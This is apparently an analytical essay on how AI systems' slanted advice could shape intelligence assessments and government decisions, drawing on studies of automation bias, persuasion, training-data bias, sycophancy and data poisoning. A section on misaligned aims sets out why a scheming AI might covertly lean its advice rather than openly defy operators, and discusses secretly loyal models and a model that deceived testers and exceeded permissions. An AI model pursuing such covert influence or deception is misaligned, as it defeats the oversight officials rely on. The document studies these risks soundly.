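Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged from a few features, such as the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look and could not see every feature clearly.

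In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and the participant could keep or change her own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on the participant's AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and use. The predicted rate rose from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The figures come from different people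 at one point in time, so they cannot show that a training course would change how often any one person switches answers.

Confidence also affected how often participants changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got none of the practice rounds right did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. Telling participants that the AI had passed extensive testing made a substantial difference only to those who already trusted AI more than the median participant.

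Changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and random guessing between two answers would give 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, even from a source they know little about. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people will defer to a machine on a security task, but weaker evidence that they defer too much. It is also weak evidence of how someone with ten years' experience identifying aircraft would respond.

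The participants in the West Point study were closer to that person. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy to do the same experiment, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture.

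Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

The cadets also seem to have weighed the advice sensibly, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. Neither factor had a significant effect on the young people in the public sample.

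Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, which at West Point includes teaching on AI, made the cadets better calibrated, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52%. They also took part three years after the public sample, when AI tools were much more familiar. The gap remained after adjustments for practice scores and AI background, which supports the researchers' explanation, but cadets differ from other students in many ways that no survey index measures.

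The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public did so in 45.1%, so aversion to AI advice appears far more common than automation bias in both groups. These rates are probably too high. The 702 participants each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 1,592, which suggests that it covers all such rounds, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

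If so, the study does not show how often people refused a correction they needed. It also does not show that cadets and the public were equally stubborn, since the cadets probably had fewer wrong first answers to correct. Some participants probably still ignored useful advice, as the crew of the Vincennes did, and an agency that worried only about automation bias could make its analysts more likely to do the same.

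Neither experiment measured errors of omission. Only people who had just received advice could revise their answers, so nobody could miss something because the system gave no advice. This is a serious gap when applying the results to intelligence work, where much of the software's effect comes from what it leaves out.

### What a language model adds

The adviser in these experiments gave a verdict without reasons. A language model can give reasons, add more on request and answer objections. An analyst has to justify what she writes, and working out the justification might lead her to question the judgement. When a model supplies a paragraph of support with its judgement, it has already done some of that work for her.

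In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a consistent lean in a model's output carries over into people's policy choices. They asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city mayor and divide money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each participant sent a first split to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, discussed it in at least three messages and then made a final split. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to lean liberal for some participants and conservative for others, and left it neutral for the rest.

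Participants' final budgets moved towards the model's slant, even when it went against their own party. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. About 54% of participants with a slanted model said afterwards that it was biased. Their budgets shifted about as much as those of participants who had not noticed, although the sample was too small to rule out that noticing the bias slightly reduced the shift.

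The slanted models' responses covered different aspects of the subject from the neutral model's, but did not use significantly different persuasion techniques. The conservative model's responses included more about security and defence, for example, and the liberal model's more about fairness and equality. A model could similarly describe the laboratory's three tanks as capacity to grow pathogens or as capacity to make vaccines, and a reviewer who checked the number of tanks would find both descriptions accurate.

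Fisher and colleagues wrote the slant into the model's instructions, so it may have been stronger than an unintended one. They tested amateurs with a model that is now old, and measured the effect only immediately afterwards.

Newer models have done well against much stronger competition. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, was still cautious about influence, stating that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Later that year, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported that AI was more persuasive than skilled people who were paid to win (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

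The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

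The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. When participants could donate some of their £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more than those who had had an unrelated chat, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the unrelated-chat group.

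The AI was probably more persuasive than human debaters because it produced more material. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had since been coached. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views shifted better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

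In the policy experiments, the models had instructions to persuade people by providing information. An agency would tell its drafting tool to inform analysts, not persuade them, but the difference may be smaller than it sounds because the models' output would look much like a helpful briefing. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take an analyst just over six hours, so she would probably check a few and accept the rest.

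Expertise may offer some protection, though these results suggest it is limited. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Even the better-informed participants were members of the public who had signed up for online surveys, not specialists.

Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about public opinion, where elections may be years away, but less so for an official who has to decide within two weeks, because sanctions she imposes on the laboratory will remain in force after the argument's effect on her has worn off.

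### How advice reaches someone who never saw it

A simple measure can express how far a person follows advice. Take the distance she moved from her first estimate, and divide it by the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. The measure does not show how much weight she should have given it. If the adviser knows much more than she does, a weight of 0.5 may be too low.

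In a hypothetical case, an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a laboratory makes weapons. An AI system that has read the same reports estimates 80%, and she revises her estimate to 60%. She has moved 20 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so she has given the system's advice a weight of 0.5. She then briefs an official whose own first estimate is 30%. The official gives the analyst's figure a weight of 0.7 and so moves 0.7 × 30 = 21 points, to 51%.

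If the analyst had stayed at 40%, the official would have moved only 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, to 37%. The system therefore added 14 points to the official's estimate, which is the two weights multiplied by the gap between the system's estimate and the analyst's original one (0.5 × 0.7 × 40 = 14). If the government imposes export controls whenever the official's estimate is above 50%, the system has changed the decision of someone who never saw its output and may not know it exists.

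Small changes can change the outcome when the estimate is close to the threshold. In each row below, the official starts at 30% and gives the analyst a weight of 0.7.

| What the analyst hears and does | Analyst's final figure | Official's final figure | Export controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system; stays at 40% | 40% | 37% | No |
| System advises 75%; weight 0.5 | 57.5% | 49% | No |
| System advises 80%; weight 0.5 | 60% | 51% | Yes |
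| System advises 80%; weight 0.4 | 56% | 48% | No |

Either a five-point slant in the system, from 75% to 80%, or a slightly more trusting analyst is enough to bring in the controls. The same 14 points would not have changed the decision of an official who would otherwise have ended at 10% or 90%. Such systems are thus likely to influence estimates much more often than they influence what a state does.

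Real officials rarely combine percentages like this, but *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on how they treat the two links in the chain. The researchers conducted the study for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the British government. They held interviews or focus groups with 30 people, mostly from the assessment and intelligence bodies, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used invented output from an AI classifier to respond to a fictional threat to an election.

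The officials examined the AI-derived intelligence much more closely than they normally examine other sources. They wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret, and they trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes. They saw its output as a reason to investigate further, and would not take high-stakes action on it alone. This behaviour is closer to aversion to AI than to automation bias. The evidence comes from one exercise in January 2024, and the officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

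They were also reacting to intelligence they knew came from AI. In the ordinary British process, officials should be able to take analysts' confidence ratings at face value. One participant told Hughes and colleagues that a report "has gone wrong" if its reader needs any skill to interpret it. Most participants thought finished assessments would usually need to state only that AI had played a part, because the analyst is responsible for allowing for the AI's limitations.

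This division of labour is sensible, since ministers don't have time to audit a classifier. But it also means that an official's caution about AI may never come into play. For example, an experienced analyst might raise an estimate from 40% to 60% after seeing a machine's estimate of 80%. The official might give the 80% little weight if she knew it came from a machine, but she has no obvious reason to discount the analyst's 60%, even though the machine's estimate raised it.

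### Trained analysts under review

None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts, and there are reasons to expect them to do better than the participants. Hughes and colleagues note that British assessment staff learn to think critically, challenge one another and be sceptical of information. Analysts also usually have longer than ten seconds, and know far more about their subject than the public knew about aircraft. If the West Point results reflect training, they suggest that training can cut errors of commission by about half, at least when people can check the answer themselves.

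Scepticism works best when the sceptic has something to check against, which intelligence analysts often lack. A cadet identifying an aircraft can look again at its tail, but an analyst cannot learn from a picture what a laboratory's owners intend to do with their tanks. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that manual corroboration could cancel out a system's gain in speed, and checking its reading of several thousand documents could take longer than the system saved.

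The order of work may also matter. Every experiment described here asked people for their own answer before giving them advice. An AI co-worker of the kind the CIA plans would help draft the key judgement, so an analyst might see the system's answer before forming her own. People tend to give too much weight to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an early AI-derived attack warning that continues to shape officials' sense of the threat after human analysts have judged an attack less likely. Without the analyst's first estimate, the agency also could not calculate the weight of advice to tell how far she had moved.

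Training in critical thinking probably helps least when an AI system leaves something out, because analysts have no claim to be sceptical about. Hughes and colleagues warn that AI triage could lead analysts to search the same material repeatedly and ignore the rest.

Review by colleagues can quite easily break the chain in the invented case. Suppose a reviewer who has never seen the system's output reads the reports and persuades the analyst to lower the estimate from 60% to 50%. The official then settles on 44%, and the government does not impose controls. A reviewer who checks the system's output first will see 80%, and may tell the analyst that 60% looks cautious.

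## Where a slant in an AI system's output can come from

In the invented case, the AI system estimated an 80% chance that the laboratory makes weapons, and the analyst had estimated 40%. If the system's estimate was too high, it may have made a random error, and its next estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Or it may have a slant, a consistent lean towards some conclusions, and will probably overestimate the chance for the next laboratory too.

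Random errors partly cancel over many reports, but a slant does not. Suppose a system's estimates typically miss by 15 percentage points in either direction, and also run 5 points too high on average. Over n independent reports, the typical error of the average is:

typical error = √(slant² + random error² / n)

For a single report this gives √(25 + 225), or 15.8 points, nearly all of it from random error. For 100 reports it gives √(25 + 2.25), or 5.2 points, nearly all of it from slant. An official who makes one decision on one report should worry more about random error, while a government that makes hundreds of decisions with the same system should worry more about slant.

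A slant can also build up within a single assessment. An analyst might start at even odds on a claim and read summaries of ten documents that, read in full, would leave her there. If each summary overstates its document enough to multiply her odds by 1.2, she will end at about 6 to 1 (1.2 to the tenth power is 6.2). If five summaries overstated the case by that factor and five understated it, the errors would cancel out and she would end at even odds.

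Asking a system the same question several times reveals random error, because the answers vary, but it doesn't reveal a slant, which shifts all the answers in the same direction. Finding a slant requires changing something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the language of the question, and checking whether the answer changes. What to change depends on where the slant comes from.

### Training data that covers the world unevenly

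Language models learn mostly from text on the web, and some countries and languages supply far more of it than others. When a country or language has little text online, one prolific publisher can account for much of it. That publisher may be a government, since governments publish a great deal and rarely charge for it.

The best evidence that state media in training data affects a model's answers comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages that matched news articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents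 came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

The team then gave extra training to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. Almost 80% of the time, the version trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text, which suggests that the scripting mattered. However, Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, and a few thousand articles might have much less effect on a model trained on more of it.

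Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where the media were less free, commercial models described the government more favourably in the country's language. This is a correlation, and the researchers believe any influence so far has been unintentional. Still, if the laboratory is in a country whose newspapers can print only the health ministry's account, a model may lean towards the vaccine explanation when an analyst questions it in the local language.

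Newer models also answer differently in different languages. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) put twenty statements about the war in Ukraine to GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages. He scored the answers from −100 to 100 by subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but the score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

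The evidence may support a lean towards Ukraine, but the evidence does not change with the language of the question, so at least some of those scores must be inaccurate. Chupilkin did not trace the differences to particular training texts or test the situation most common in an agency, where an analyst asks in English about documents in another language.

A system can also pick up a slant after training if it searches for documents before it answers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, had models answer questions about territorial disputes using articles from state media. The answers moved towards the claims of whichever country had published the articles, especially when the articles were in English and meant for foreign readers. An intelligence tool that summarises public sources could be affected in the same way, even if its model was trained on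 balanced text.

In the English web text that Li and colleagues examined, outlets under state editorial control produced 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share jumped late in that period, mainly because editorially independent broadcasters had begun to block the programs that collect web pages. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the shift matters little for most questions. In Uyghur, however, state media supplied 17.8% of all the pages collected, and controlled outlets produced over half of those. The database behind the study now also labels the US agency that runs Voice of America as "controlled", so the category is not limited to authoritarian governments.

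An agency could look for this kind of slant by asking the same question in several languages, as Chupilkin did. This test would miss any slant that the answers share across all the languages.

### Leanings that differ between models

Developers decide which texts to keep in the training data, how large to make a model and which answers to reward when they train it to be an assistant. These choices can lead two models to give different advice on the same facts. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' judgements of political figures vary with the region where the developer is based, although the effect of region is hard to separate from that of language.

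Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested seven models on foreign policy in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). They started with 400 expert-written scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and swapped in different countries to produce more than 66,000 questions. For each question, the model had to recommend one of two or three courses of action.

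The models differed significantly only on escalation. Qwen2 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the smallest Llama model recommended force more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developer's nationality does not explain this, because the smallest Llama model also chose force considerably more often than a larger Llama model from the same company.

The advice also depended on which country was receiving it. When the only options were to use force or not, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The scenarios have no correct answers, so these results show that the models lean differently, but not which of them leans too far. All the questions were in English, and companies have since replaced all seven models.

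Users can change such leanings quite easily, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). In the paper's war game, one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers varied the model's "temperature", which controls how random its choices are, or added a short passage to its instructions.

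| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The effect of temperature may reflect random error more than slant. On a scale from −2 to 60, an occasional wild choice can raise the average a lot but hardly lower it, so a less random model would score lower even if its usual choice stayed the same. Reducing randomness also does not make different models agree, since Jensen and colleagues set the temperature of their open models to zero and still found large differences between them.

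Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that an agency need not accept a model's leanings as delivered. But they tested only one small model, and they did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their goals. Telling a model to consider de-escalation also replaces the developer's slant with one the user has chosen. That may be what an agency wants, provided the people who read the advice know about the instruction.

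The think tank's researchers later tried to separate stable leanings from random variation by putting 9,514 questions to eight newer models, five times each (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). On escalation questions, the share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, not use. All five answers to a question matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

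Much of what looks like a slant in a single test may therefore be chance, so an analyst who asked once and got an alarming answer would learn little about the model and possibly less about the crisis. For DeepSeek, another Chinese model, 78% of the nuclear recommendations came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

Some differences held up across runs. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States, the lowest rate for any country. In the 2025 benchmark, however, the United States was among the countries that received the most forceful advice. The two tests used different models and questions, and some of the variation may reflect countries' real nuclear policies. It would still be a mistake to apply a finding about one kind of decision to another.

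In the scenarios closest to the laboratory case, the models chose how strongly a state should act against another state's nuclear programme. Every model chose a middle course most of the time. Claude recommended doing nothing in 48% of answers, more than any other model, and DeepSeek recommended the strongest response most often, in 9%. An agency that switched from one to the other could start giving the official different options even if the evidence and the policy stayed the same.

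An agency could detect leanings of this kind by running the same file through several suppliers' models, but it would miss any leaning that all the models share. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders. None of them chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure, so an agency comparing the three would have seen no difference between them on this point.

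### Pleasing the person who asks

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate an answer more highly when it matches what they already think. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The direction of the resulting slant depends on the user's views. Given the same reports, the same system may make a case for sanctions to an official who favors them and a case for patience to one who prefers to wait.

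Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that the laboratory makes weapons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. She asks for an assessment of "the weapons site", and an analyst puts her wording into the system. The system returns a well-argued case that the laboratory makes weapons. The official treats it as new evidence and doubles her odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If the system's conclusion came from her wording, she has counted her own opinion twice.

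Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied a related problem, in which models leave out doubts that would get in the way of useful advice. He wrote six business scenarios in which two things occurred together but the data could not show that one caused the other. In one, firms that adopted AI had lower labour costs but also differed from other firms in size and industry. He gave each scenario to four models, ten times as a request for academic analysis and ten times as a request for management advice.

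The models raised specific doubts about cause and effect in 92% to 100% of answers in the academic version, but in only 7% to 18% in the advisory version. The wording of the request seems to have mattered a great deal. In the five scenarios where the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, only 1 of 200 answers contained an adequate warning. In the sixth, where the user asked how to judge the matter, 34 of 40 answers contained one.

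When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", between 73% and 100% of their answers met the standard. The models evidently could identify the problems but had left them out at first. However, his academic request had used almost the same phrase, so he was partly comparing models he had told to think about causes with models he had not. The scoring was also not fully independent, because one of the four models graded all the answers and Okumura himself checked a sample of 50.

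The study suggests a risk for officials who ask a model for material they can use, such as talking points. It did not test whether models repeat a user's opinion, and none of its scenarios concerned intelligence. Suppose deliveries to the laboratory doubled after a general took over the ministry that runs it. A model asked to assess that fact might list explanations other than the general's takeover, such as a vaccination campaign, but if asked for talking points before a meeting, it might confidently attribute the increase to the general.

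Averaging over many users could hide a slant towards each user's own opinion, because slants in opposite directions may cancel out. A tester can detect it by asking the same question twice, once as a user who believes the weapons programme exists and once as a user who doubts it. If the assessment changes with the user's apparent belief, at least part of it came from the user.

### Deliberate shaping

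Someone may also introduce a slant deliberately. A supplier has the most direct means of doing so, since it trains the model and writes its standing instructions. According to Waight and colleagues, Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

A government can require suppliers to shape their models' output. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes rules that oblige Chinese companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Such restrictions can also affect answers about health. According to *DeepSeek for healthcare*, when a user asked about the Chinese government's past public-health failings, DeepSeek's model replied that it was "important to focus on the positive achievements". An analyst who relied on that model to investigate an outbreak near a laboratory might receive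 the official account without knowing it.

Outsiders can try to influence a model through the text it learns from. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat, a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material in several European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built for European languages, cites the network as a reason to filter Russian state propaganda out of the training data. Such filtering is defensible, but it also deliberately shapes the model. A model that had seen none of Moscow's arguments might be worse at helping an analyst anticipate them.

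Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in training data to give a model a hidden behaviour, may not require a large volume of material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents needed stayed small and roughly constant as models and their training sets grew. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

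The main experiments made models write nonsense, a simple and harmless behaviour, and used models much smaller than today's leading ones. Making a model subtly overrate the danger of foreign laboratories is very different, and later training might weaken or remove what an attacker had planted. The result gives agencies a good reason to ask suppliers where their training data came from, but it is not evidence that anyone has slanted a model that an agency uses.

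Someone who deliberately slants a model can limit the slant to the few subjects that matter to them, so a general test might miss it. The best ways to detect it are probably to check records of what went into the model and who changed it, and to compare the model with ones that other companies built from different data. Comparison would help less if the slant came from planted web pages that every company had collected.

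### Aims of the system's own

In all the cases so far, a system's slant comes from the text it learned from or from what some person wanted. AI safety researchers also worry about misaligned systems, whose training has left them pursuing an outcome nobody intended. A system pursues an outcome in this sense if, across many situations, it chooses outputs that tend to bring that outcome about, and it can do this without being conscious or malicious.

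Some of them argue that such a system could gain more from giving trusted advice than from acting openly. If it openly defied its operators, they would probably switch it off. If it gave good advice almost all the time, officials would come to rely on it, and they have budgets, armed forces and legal powers that the system lacks. A slight lean on the few questions that affected its aim could then achieve a good deal. In symbols, suppose open action would gain G with probability p, and advice would gain an average of g on each of N decisions before anyone noticed. Advice is the better course if:

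N × g > p × G

A government makes many decisions, so N could be large enough for this to hold even if g is tiny.

Much depends on whether advice delivers g. As with the export controls, a shift in an official's estimate matters only if the estimate is already near her threshold. The system's aim would also have to survive the supplier's updates, and the system would need a fairly good idea of which assessments would further that aim. Models that give the same answer all five times to fewer than half of the questions about a nuclear crisis seem too inconsistent to pursue a long-term aim well, although more capable systems may be more consistent. If the argument is right, outsiders would see very little. That makes it hard to refute, but it also means that the absence of visible trouble cannot count as evidence for it.

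*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments even if no AI system had aims of its own. It says that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and staff government institutions. Even a dictatorship needs police and intelligence officers, who can question or refuse orders. If AI systems took over this work, the state would depend less on people's cooperation. Politicians might keep their formal powers while turning to AI for advice on what laws to pass and how to write them. Any state that held back would be at a disadvantage against its rivals.

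In an intelligence agency, for example, an analyst who thinks that "probably supports a weapons programme" goes beyond the evidence can refuse to write it, complain to her superiors or resign. If a system drafts the sentence and a manager approves it, there may be nobody left in the process who would object. The CIA's plans for AI co-workers and the calls for faster review show the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

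Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity, a claim that goes far beyond what an agency's purchases can support. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also assume that people will not step in as they lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each pressure makes the others harder to resist. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

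An AI system could also secretly serve a person's aims. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group with control over AI development could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. If those systems helped to build their successors, later models might inherit the loyalty. The paper is mainly about seizures of power, but in an intelligence agency a hidden loyalty could have a more limited effect, such as assessments that consistently favoured one leader's policy or one company's interests. The paper proposes independent audits of models for such loyalties, since the people who benefit from them could hardly be trusted to check. No public evidence shows that any deployed system has a hidden loyalty.

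The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the main opposing view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that a capable system has power only if organisations grant it. They say organisations tend to do this slowly where mistakes would be serious, after the system has proved reliable in less important work. On this view, deception is an engineering problem that developers should look for before and after release. The senior British officials who wanted corroboration before acting on AI-derived intelligence behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

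This argument is strong where reliability is easy to observe, but weaker in intelligence work, where feedback is slow. Analysts could come to trust a system because it translates and sorts well, before anyone has properly tested its judgements about foreign governments' intentions. Caution about granting power also helps less when a system gains influence through drafts and summaries, because nobody has to formally decide to give it that influence.

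In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of what it found in internal tests. The model sometimes deceived people and did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Such problems can therefore appear in a leading company's newest model, and the company can find them before release.

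The episode is much weaker evidence that a model had an aim of its own. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could lead it to overstep its limits or misreport its work without any larger purpose. Overstepping limits is also fairly easy to notice, unlike the patient, trustworthy advice in the argument about misaligned advisers. The tests concerned the model's conduct, so they provide little evidence about whether its assessments of foreign governments would be slanted.

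No intelligence agency has publicly reported a case in which a system's own aims distorted its assessments. Agencies would have reasons to keep such a case secret, and they might not recognise one, because an estimate that is 5 points too high looks the same whether the cause is a planted document, a flattering answer or too many articles from one ministry. An agency that found a slant should probably check the training data and the wording of its questions first, because researchers have measured the effects of both in commercial models.

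## Decisions on biotechnology

An estimate 5 points too high is harder to catch in biology than in most subjects intelligence agencies cover. A missile silo has few civilian uses, but the tanks in the invented laboratory could be for vaccines or weapons, and even a perfect photograph would not show which. Few officials can check a technical claim about what such equipment could produce. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), a report by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to advise it, includes a part on giving the government more expertise of its own.

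Errors can also last for years. Before the Gulf War of 1991, US agencies judged that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. In 1995, after inspectors had confronted it with evidence of its imports and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law had defected, Iraq admitted to about 30,000 litres. Analysts who remembered this underestimate later tended to assume that Iraq was hiding more than they could see, which contributed to an overestimate.

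Assessments of this kind inform at least four government decisions: how to respond to a foreign programme, which foreign companies to restrict, how much to spend on biotechnology at home, and how to regulate risky research. Public examples of an AI system shaping any of these decisions are hard to find. But the CIA plans to introduce AI co-workers, and its specialists in foreign biology will presumably use them.

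### Iraq's mobile laboratories

The best-documented failure in judging a foreign biological programme involved no AI. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies told the government with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They had previously said only that it could have them. The change rested largely on claims by an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described these plants to the UN Security Council as part of the case against Iraq, and the United States invaded the following month. Investigators never found the plants, and the CIA eventually concluded that Curveball had made them up, perhaps to win asylum.

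Nobody can say whether the United States would have gone to war without the informant Curveball, because the government had other claims and motives. But an official inquiry traced how his story reached Powell's speech, so outsiders can see where people could have stopped it.

A foreign intelligence service controlled access to Curveball and would not let the Americans question him. It passed his account to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA's collectors did not try to establish whether he was reliable, because they saw their job as passing on information. They left the judgement to analysts, who could tell only that his story was detailed and technically plausible. The agencies called him "credible" in that narrow sense, but a lay reader would have thought someone had checked the man himself.

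The wording of the assessments became more confident over time. In December 2000 an assessment referred to "credible reporting from a single source" and added that the agencies could not confirm production. By October 2001 analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" biological agents, and in September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that it had mobile plants. The October 2002 estimate attributed the claim about the plants to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and two other people had supplied one each. The agencies also used a report from another man whom the DIA had declared a fabricator five months earlier. The DIA had not recalled his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning.

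A hundred reports from one person are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. If he is telling the truth, the programme exists. If he is inventing it, his reports say nothing either way, and the chance of a programme is whatever it was without him. So:

chance of a programme = t + (1 − t) × p

Here t is the chance that he is truthful, and p is the chance that the programme exists if he is not. With invented values of 60% for t and 30% for p, the probability that the programme exists is 72%. Another fifty reports would raise it only if they made him more credible. An analyst would have to be about 93% sure that he is truthful to reach 95%. A reader who also started at 30% but treated the reports as independent would reach 94% after twenty reports, if each one multiplied her odds by 1.2.

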